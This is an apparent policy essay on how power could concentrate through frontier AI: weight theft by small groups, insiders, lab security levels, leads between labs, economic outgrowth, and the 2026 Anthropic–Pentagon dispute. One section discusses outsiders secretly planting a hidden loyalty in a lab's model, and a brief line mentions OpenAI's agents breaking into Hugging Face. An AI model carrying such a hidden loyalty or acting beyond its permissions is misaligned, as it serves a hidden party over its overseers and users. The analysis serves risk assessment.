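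A company can rent the chips by the hour, and smaller models need much less hardware. But the rent goes to chip and data-centre firms. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* treats these firms as the bottleneck for open models too. Governments can also restrict access to the chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, which restricts what they can run even when the model weights are free.

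Open weights therefore spread control mainly to organisations that can pay for hardware and staff to adapt a model. Thousands of companies, universities and public bodies could do that, far more than the handful of people who direct training at a frontier lab. Most individuals would still use AI through a service that someone else runs. They would have no more control than Larkfield's customers have, though they could more easily leave for a competitor.

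## The view that small outside groups could gain control

A fifth view is that power could pass to a group that takes a frontier model it neither built nor owns, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist organisation or a political faction. The group might do this because it can't afford frontier AI or because the labs refuse to serve it. It wouldn't need billions of dollars or years of research, because a lab would already have spent the money and done the research.

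A small outside group could steal a model's weights, recruit somebody inside a lab, get a model trained to secretly serve the group, or mount a political attack with models that anyone can use. Whichever route it took, the group would still lack something that a lab or a government has.

### What a stolen model is worth

Frontier models are expensive to train but fairly cheap to run. According to a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only compute and the model's architecture (its basic structure) to run the model, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Thieves can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

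RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody gained political power from either leak, but those models could do far less than today's.

A thief's power would depend partly on how many copies of the model they could run. By the estimate of Davidson and colleagues, the largest AI company of 2030 could run 1 million to 10 billion copies on the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips. Suppose a group steals that company's model and rents 10,000 chips, or 0.01% of the developer's compute:

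- 1 million × 0.0001 = 100 copies, on the highest estimate of the brain's computing power
- 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million copies, on the lowest

The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of compute, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Chips | Share of the developer's compute | Copies | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 to 100 million | $48 million |
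| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 to 1 million | $480,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1 to 10,000 | $4,800 |

Each copy would be as capable as the developer's own and would work around the clock, so even 100 copies would do the work of about 500 people. A team of 500 expert hackers would be formidable. But the developer would have 10,000 times as many copies, so the group would lose any contest that depends on the total amount of work, such as designing better weapons or better AI. The group would also need almost half a million dollars a day and a cloud company that didn't look closely at its customers.

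The stolen model would soon be out of date, too, especially if automated research sped up progress at the lab. To train a successor, the group would need researchers and far more chips. Even established labs struggle to get enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The group could try to steal each new model instead, but it would have to get past the lab's security every time.

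### How well labs guard their weights

RAND defines five security levels by which attackers a system could probably keep out. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
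| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify the ratings.

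The exact rating matters even more for small groups than for the Chinese spies the coverage focused on. A lab that has fully reached level 3 should be able to keep out criminals and terrorists, so these groups would probably get its weights only if a state stole them and then shared or lost them. A lab slightly below level 3 might lose its weights to a criminal syndicate or a single angry employee.

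The labs don't seem to have moved up much in the past eighteen months, while AI has made attackers more capable. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force on level 5, but labs don't state their levels publicly, so this personal estimate allows only a rough comparison. Level 3 is achievable, however. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (RAND, 2026) sets out 262 security controls that RAND expects a developer could put in place within six to twelve months.

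Some people inside the labs are pessimistic about stopping a state from stealing from them. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, said that security staff had told him, "Of course we’re probably penetrated by the CCP already," referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it could take something if it really wanted to. He said they saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. The account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, and Kokotajlo co-wrote a scenario in which China steals an American model. But it fits the later ratings, since a level 3 system isn't meant to stop a determined state.

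Better security would slow the labs down, which partly explains why they haven't done more. Thiergart doubts that they could adopt the strict separation of information used in secret government programmes, because it would reduce their productivity too much. But in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights from theft, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure shows that Anthropic has been looking hard, but we can't tell from it how many problems remain.

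### Winning over an insider

A small group that couldn't break into a lab might bribe or threaten someone who works there, or get one of its own members hired. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A state can offer more money and make worse threats than a gang can, but both need only one employee to cooperate.

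An insider's knowledge might be more useful than the files they can copy. Another report by RAND explains that a lab's research methods are harder to protect than its weights, because the weights can be kept on a few guarded servers while the methods are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. Thiergart notes that an important discovery may take up only a couple of lines of code. A rival lab could use such a secret immediately, but a political faction without researchers or a large data centre could do little with it except sell it.

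A case from April 2026 shows how outsiders might benefit from people with inside access, although no one has reported that it involved stolen weights. A handful of people in a private online chat group began using Claude Mythos Preview, a hacking-capable model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, on the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where the model was hosted. They didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

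The group could use the restricted model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew how they were getting in. Still, they were using the model before most of the world's defenders had it. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also assumed that China had the model, but gave no direct evidence.

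The second case is still before the courts. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research and strategy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room* reports that his lawyer says he will fight the charges. Prosecutors don't explain in the complaint why he wanted the recordings, so it is not evidence that he was working for anyone else. OpenAI found no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). By the government's account, OpenAI staff found the device about two days after he planted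 it.

No theft of model weights is publicly known in these cases, but this is only mildly reassuring. RAND points out that most advanced hacking operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks.

### A secret loyalty planted for an outsider

A group could secretly make a lab's own model loyal to it instead of taking the model. Davidson and colleagues think foreign adversaries might plant such a loyalty, though they consider lab leaders the greatest risk. Thiergart warns that outsiders could sabotage a lab's training data or the model itself.

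A group that secretly made a lab's model loyal to it would have several advantages over a group that stole the model. The lab would pay for the compute, its customers would install the model in their own offices, and later models might inherit the loyalty. The group might also be harder to catch than a chief executive who did the same, because auditors who test for loyalty to likely beneficiaries might not think of an obscure group.

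It is also probably the hardest of the four routes. The group would have to change the training data or code without anyone noticing, most likely with an insider's help, and the loyalty would have to survive any later training by the lab. The researchers who planted loyalties in open-weight models had full control over those models, which an outsider wouldn't have. The group would also have no authority over the lab, which could replace the model at any time and might destroy the loyalty without ever knowing about it.

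### Political attacks with widely available models

A group could also avoid the labs' security by using a public service or an open-weight model. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Such a group might attack a power company during an election, or flood a country with false reports about the result.

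A small outside group would not have exclusive access to advanced AI, however. The police, the army and rival factions could use the same models, and some of them would have better ones. Software also can't supply the materials for a physical attack or the people to carry it out. Even a successful attack would give the group no legitimacy and might turn the public against its cause.

Governments may respond to this danger by taking more power. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called Mythos and an OpenAI model signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But his first warning was about threats to political and ideological security, including people who use AI to spread "political rumors". A government that defines the threat so broadly could use it to justify controls on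 ordinary critics as well as terrorists.

### How few people could disrupt a state

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people who worry about AI-enabled coups argued that tools like it reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state. A serious attack on a government's computer systems used to take a team of specialists. If AI can find and exploit software flaws by itself, a few people with less training could do the same work faster. A smaller team also has fewer members who might back out or inform the police. A limited attack at the right moment, such as during a disputed election, might decide the outcome.

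The first part of this argument is convincing. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that such an attack no longer needs many skilled people. Mythos-level hacking ability also didn't stay restricted for long, since a Chinese open-weight model reportedly matched it by September.

Defenders can fix software flaws before AI hacking abilities spread. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a cybersecurity model to a limited group of organisations first. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. An attacker who gets a similar model later can't exploit those flaws in an updated browser.

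Early access makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Mythos reached unauthorised users on its first day, and a small hospital or town council may take months to install a fix that a large technology company installs overnight. Some damage also can't be repaired. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened existing encryption, and large technology companies backed a faster move to stronger methods. That move will protect new messages, but ProtoThema points out that foreign spies may already have stored old ones to decrypt later.

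Even a group that gets through these defences would be far from ruling the country. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's government and disrupted its tax and customs systems for weeks. The president declared a national emergency, and Conti threatened to overthrow the government. The government refused to pay the ransom and stayed in office. Disrupting the tax system did not give Conti the power to collect taxes itself.

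To rule, a group needs soldiers, police and civil servants who follow its orders, or machines that can replace them. A hundred copies of a stolen model couldn't run a country's ministries. Davidson and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, in which a group hacks an army's autonomous weapons, disables some and takes command of the rest, so that it has armed force without recruiting soldiers. This could happen only in a country that had already automated much of its army, and it would be harder if the weapons came from several suppliers and ran on different software.

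A small group would have better prospects if it worked with someone who already had a claim to office, such as a general or a defeated president. The group could paralyse the government for a few days by hacking it, while its partner declared an emergency and took charge. But most of the power would then go to the partner, especially a general who commanded the army, because the group would have only an ageing AI model and no way to enforce what it had been promised.

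## How long a leading lab can stay ahead

A stolen model loses value as its developer builds better ones, and a developer's lead shrinks as its rivals catch up. How long rivals take to catch up matters to all five views. If one lab stays far ahead for years, its leaders can have exclusive access to the best AI, and nobody outside the lab has a model good enough to check the lab's models for a secret loyalty. If several labs stay within a few months of each other, customers can switch between them, governments can buy from more than one, and chip makers can sell to whichever lab bids the most.

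A long lead wouldn't settle whether lab leaders or governments gain more power, because a state might find it easier to take over one dominant lab than five equal ones, as long as it acted before the lab became too strong. But a long lead would make it much less likely that rival firms and users will share the technology. It would also let the lab's shareholders keep profits that competition would otherwise pass on to suppliers and customers.

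### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, automates its research while six months ahead of its closest rival, and starts to progress four times as fast as before. The rival does the same once it reaches the level at which Larkfield automated. The table shows progress from that level, in months of work at the old pace.

| Months since Larkfield automated | Larkfield's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
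|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

The rival still reaches each new level six months after Larkfield, but the gap between them has grown from half a year of progress at the old pace to two years. The gap widens only while Larkfield alone has automated research.

Larkfield's lead in time is how long it has to act before a rival can do the same things, and its lead in progress determines how one-sided a contest would be in the meantime. Both depend on what the rival can do, as the next table shows for 18 months after Larkfield automates.

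| Rival | Its pace before and after automating | Behind in time | Behind in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1×, then 4× | 6 months | 24 months |
| Copies Larkfield's methods early | 2×, then 4× | 3 months | 12 months |
| Keeps copying after it automates | 1×, then 5× | 3 months, and shrinking | 12 months, and shrinking |
| Lacks compute | 1×, then 2× | 12 months, and growing | 48 months, and growing |

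Copying helps most at the start, because it shortens the time the rival spends working at the old pace. Compute matters more later, because a rival with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers. In the last row, the rival keeps falling further behind indefinitely.

The fourfold speed-up might not last. If new ideas became so hard to find that Larkfield slowed to its old pace, the rival would reach the same point six months later, and the gap would again be half a year of progress at that pace. If each improvement instead made the next one come faster, a six-month lead would amount to more and more progress.

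A lab can also use its lead to be more cautious. A six-week pause like the one Anthropic announced in November would take up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. But a rival working at four times the old pace would make about six months of progress in those six weeks, which gives the leader a strong reason not to pause.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best measurement of a real lab found a speed-up of about twofold rather than fourfold. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic from the inside. Its researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, spending on training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

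METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main measurement, which used an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought most of the current speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

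METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train AI on. If a rival had not sped up, a six-month lead would amount to 12 months of progress at METR's central estimate, 6.6 months at the bottom of Lorica's range and 17.4 months at the top.

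Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of ability began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Every major lab soon built reasoning models, so this speed-up did little to lengthen any lab's lead. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

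Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic believes it knows something its rivals don't, although McCandlish also gave ordinary commercial reasons.

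The secrecy matters because outsiders may learn about a lead only after it has grown. Anthropic published a risk report in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. Mowshowitz takes the findings as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he calls that a naive extrapolation. Even if he is right, the resulting speed-up would give one lab a long lead only if the other labs didn't get it too.

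### How close the leading labs are

If a lab doubles its rate of progress for a year, it gains a year's worth of progress at the old rate on any rival that hasn't sped up. Public rankings from autumn 2026 don't show Anthropic pulling ahead at that rate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines scores for coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The table also includes two scores from November.

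| Model | Developer | Score | Month of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | October |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | November |

The Fable score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Comparing it with the October models' scores exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI and Google also released stronger models in the following weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so first place had gone from Anthropic to Google and back within a few weeks.

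Epoch AI's own index also showed the top labs close together. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the lead than it had been since February.

Ordinary users see even less difference between models. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16 to 22 November, with 1,527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511, Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, 22nd with 1,488. By the usual formula for such ratings, the 39-point gap between first and 22nd place means that users would prefer the leader only about 56% of the time. But these votes measure taste,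 and a person who wants help with an email can't tell which model would be better at designing a chip.

If Anthropic has really doubled its pace and still isn't far ahead, the likely explanations are that its rivals sped up about as much, that it started from behind, or that its best work isn't public. Mowshowitz offers some support for the third, noting that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had mostly continued at its old rate, but that the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included. Public scores could therefore understate a gap between labs, or show one that doesn't exist, depending on what each lab hasn't released.

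Research results give some evidence of what the labs' strongest systems can do. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI could hardly have released a proof on the same day unless it had one ready or nearly ready, so neither lab can have been very far ahead in this kind of mathematics. But one of them may have had its proof for weeks and published only when it expected competition.

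### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones range from two to seven months, mostly because the estimates measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, that lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

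The lag also rises and falls. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which summarises Raschka's work, gives a lag of only 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. The lag had since grown by 29 days, simply because no better open-weight model had appeared. Earlier releases had lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. These figures show little sign that the lead, measured in days, keeps growing.

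Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports an estimate by the browser maker Mozilla that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and other evidence suggests otherwise. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12.

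The new version of the index relies more on private questions, which developers can't train their models to answer. That may explain part of the change, but the new tasks may also be harder. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Old tests become too easy to tell models apart, and new ones can be too hard for all but the leading models.

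The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. For a government worried about an attack, or a group hoping to carry one out, that figure matters more than the average over coding, science and office work.

### Chips and the gap between countries

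Chinese labs have stayed within months of American labs in software, but they are much further behind in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

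Two sites can't stand for two countries, since a lab can spread its work over several data centres or rent compute abroad. Still, the comparison gives an idea of what a shortage would cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of given ability about threefold each year. A lab with only 7% of the compute that the leader used would have to wait for a fourteenfold improvement to match it by better algorithms alone:

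log 14.3 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.4 years

The best Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up the difference through methods such as distillation and renting chips. These methods may work less well once AI does the research. Distillation transfers what a released model can do, but it doesn't supply the chips to run a million automated researchers. If a lab's speed then depends on compute, China's gap would grow every month, as in the last row of the table above.

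The United States could lose this advantage if Huawei learned to produce enough good chips. But new chip factories take years to build, so a country short of chips when automated research began would probably remain short through the first months of that research.

### Growing faster than everyone else

A lead of a few months might become permanent if the leader used it to grow much faster than the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. A country that did this could, without attacking anyone, achieve what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough for complete world domination.

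Small shares grow quickly under sustained doubling. Take an actor that produces 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3% a year:

| Year | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 14 | 99% |

It passes half in about 7 years and 99% in about 14. No country has grown nearly that fast; in recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The calculation also assumes that only one actor speeds up.

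Forethought explains why a leader could pull away even if everyone has the same technology. When machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers by building more robots and chips, and those workers produce more output. Growth may then become *superexponential*, with a growth rate that itself keeps rising, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

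Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time in years and k sets the speed. Suppose two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05. The larger then starts out growing by 10% a year and the smaller by 5%. After five years the larger country's output is three times the smaller's, and after nine years it is eleven times. The formula gives infinite output for the larger country in year ten, so it can describe only a limited period of growth.

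### What could stop a country from outgrowing the world

Trade is the first obstacle. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they traded freely with each other, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

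No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, before it could make more chips on its own. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, leaving each side's share the same. Even then, an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A country could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

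Forethought considers imitation the most serious obstacle to a leader staying ahead. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can copy it by taking apart a robot they have bought, training models on the outputs of a service, or hiring people who know how it works. Much of the new production might also happen abroad. If German workers used instructions from American AI to build robots in existing German factories, the robots would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

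To prevent this, a government would have to ban its own companies from making sales they badly wanted. Forethought doubts that a democracy would do this by default, but sees two exceptions. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI to enforce the ban, and a bloc of allies might extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought imitation would soon become much harder, because rivals can't recruit human engineers from a lab where AI does all the research. The reader believed that even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument about secret methods, but it doesn't address imitation of the robots and machines that the country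 sells abroad.

Physical limits could slow the leader too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that automated research will help least where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments, so factories would probably improve more slowly than software. Forethought adds that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others could then catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming new resources first, especially in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

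Forethought sets aside war, but a country that saw a rival heading for 99% of world output would have strong reason to consider sabotage or attack while it still could. Allies might also hesitate to help the leader, for fear of being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together despite this fear, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

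### Whether one company could do it

Forethought thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to own more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) before another lab caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company couldn't simply buy more than half of it.

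Suppose it gets hold of $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If that capital can build copies of itself and doubles every month, the company passes the rest of the world just in time:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year, rather than a month, for the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later added that much faster doubling would be more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first. If the company's lead were only 93 days, which is how far the best open-weight model currently lags, its capital would have to double about every 11 days.

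The company's government would also have to let this happen. A company can improve software inside a data centre without attracting much attention, but it could not hide hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of robots and factories. Officials would see that these could make weapons, and would probably intervene long before the company passed half.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

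METR's estimate covers one lab, so the most useful next step would be to repeat it at OpenAI, Google and a leading Chinese developer, using the same tests and access to unreleased models. Similar speed-ups at every lab would mean the leader's head start is staying about the same length, while a speed-up at only one would be the first solid evidence that a long lead was forming.

Evaluators could also record when each lab's best internal model first reaches a fixed score, and publish the dates a few months later. The dates would show how far apart the labs are without revealing their methods. If the second lab kept matching the first within three months after both had automated research, the leader's exclusive access would be brief. But if progress were four times faster than before, a three-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace, so people would also need to know what the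 leader could do with that lead, especially in hacking and weapons design.

If rivals copied a leading developer's methods, their ability to keep up would depend on how much of the world's AI compute that developer controlled. Whether the developer could outgrow the rest of the world economically depends on how fast robots and factories can build more of themselves. A company starting with $1 trillion of capital needs between eight and nine doublings to pass the rest of the world, so a lead of several months is far too short if each doubling takes a year.

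## What happens when a government tries to direct a lab

A government can step in during the months when one lab is ahead. In 2026 the US government tried to dictate the terms on which it used one lab's AI. When the lab refused, the government shut it out of military work, and later forced the lab's best public model off the market for 18 days. These conflicts are the best evidence so far on whether a state can take control of an unwilling lab.

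### The contract between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history of the relationship, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and some intelligence work, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

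That autumn, the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

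Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, even though the first would have labelled Anthropic too dangerous to buy from. Amodei refused on 26 February.

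### What the government did, and what OpenAI did

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

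Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. He never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether it could have forced Anthropic to comply.

The department was still negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

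OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they didn't get to weigh in on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Because OpenAI was ready to sell to the Pentagon, he had little need to test in court whether he could force Anthropic to sell.

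### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic lacked the access to do this to models it had already delivered.

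National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* reports that the order banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic had no basis in law, and that the government conceded this. But the ruling does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic.

The government did better under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The Act covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude through training, and the department can't use an old version forever, so the company could affect military systems even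 without a hidden off switch.

The majority also accepted Michael's worry about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to that use of Claude.

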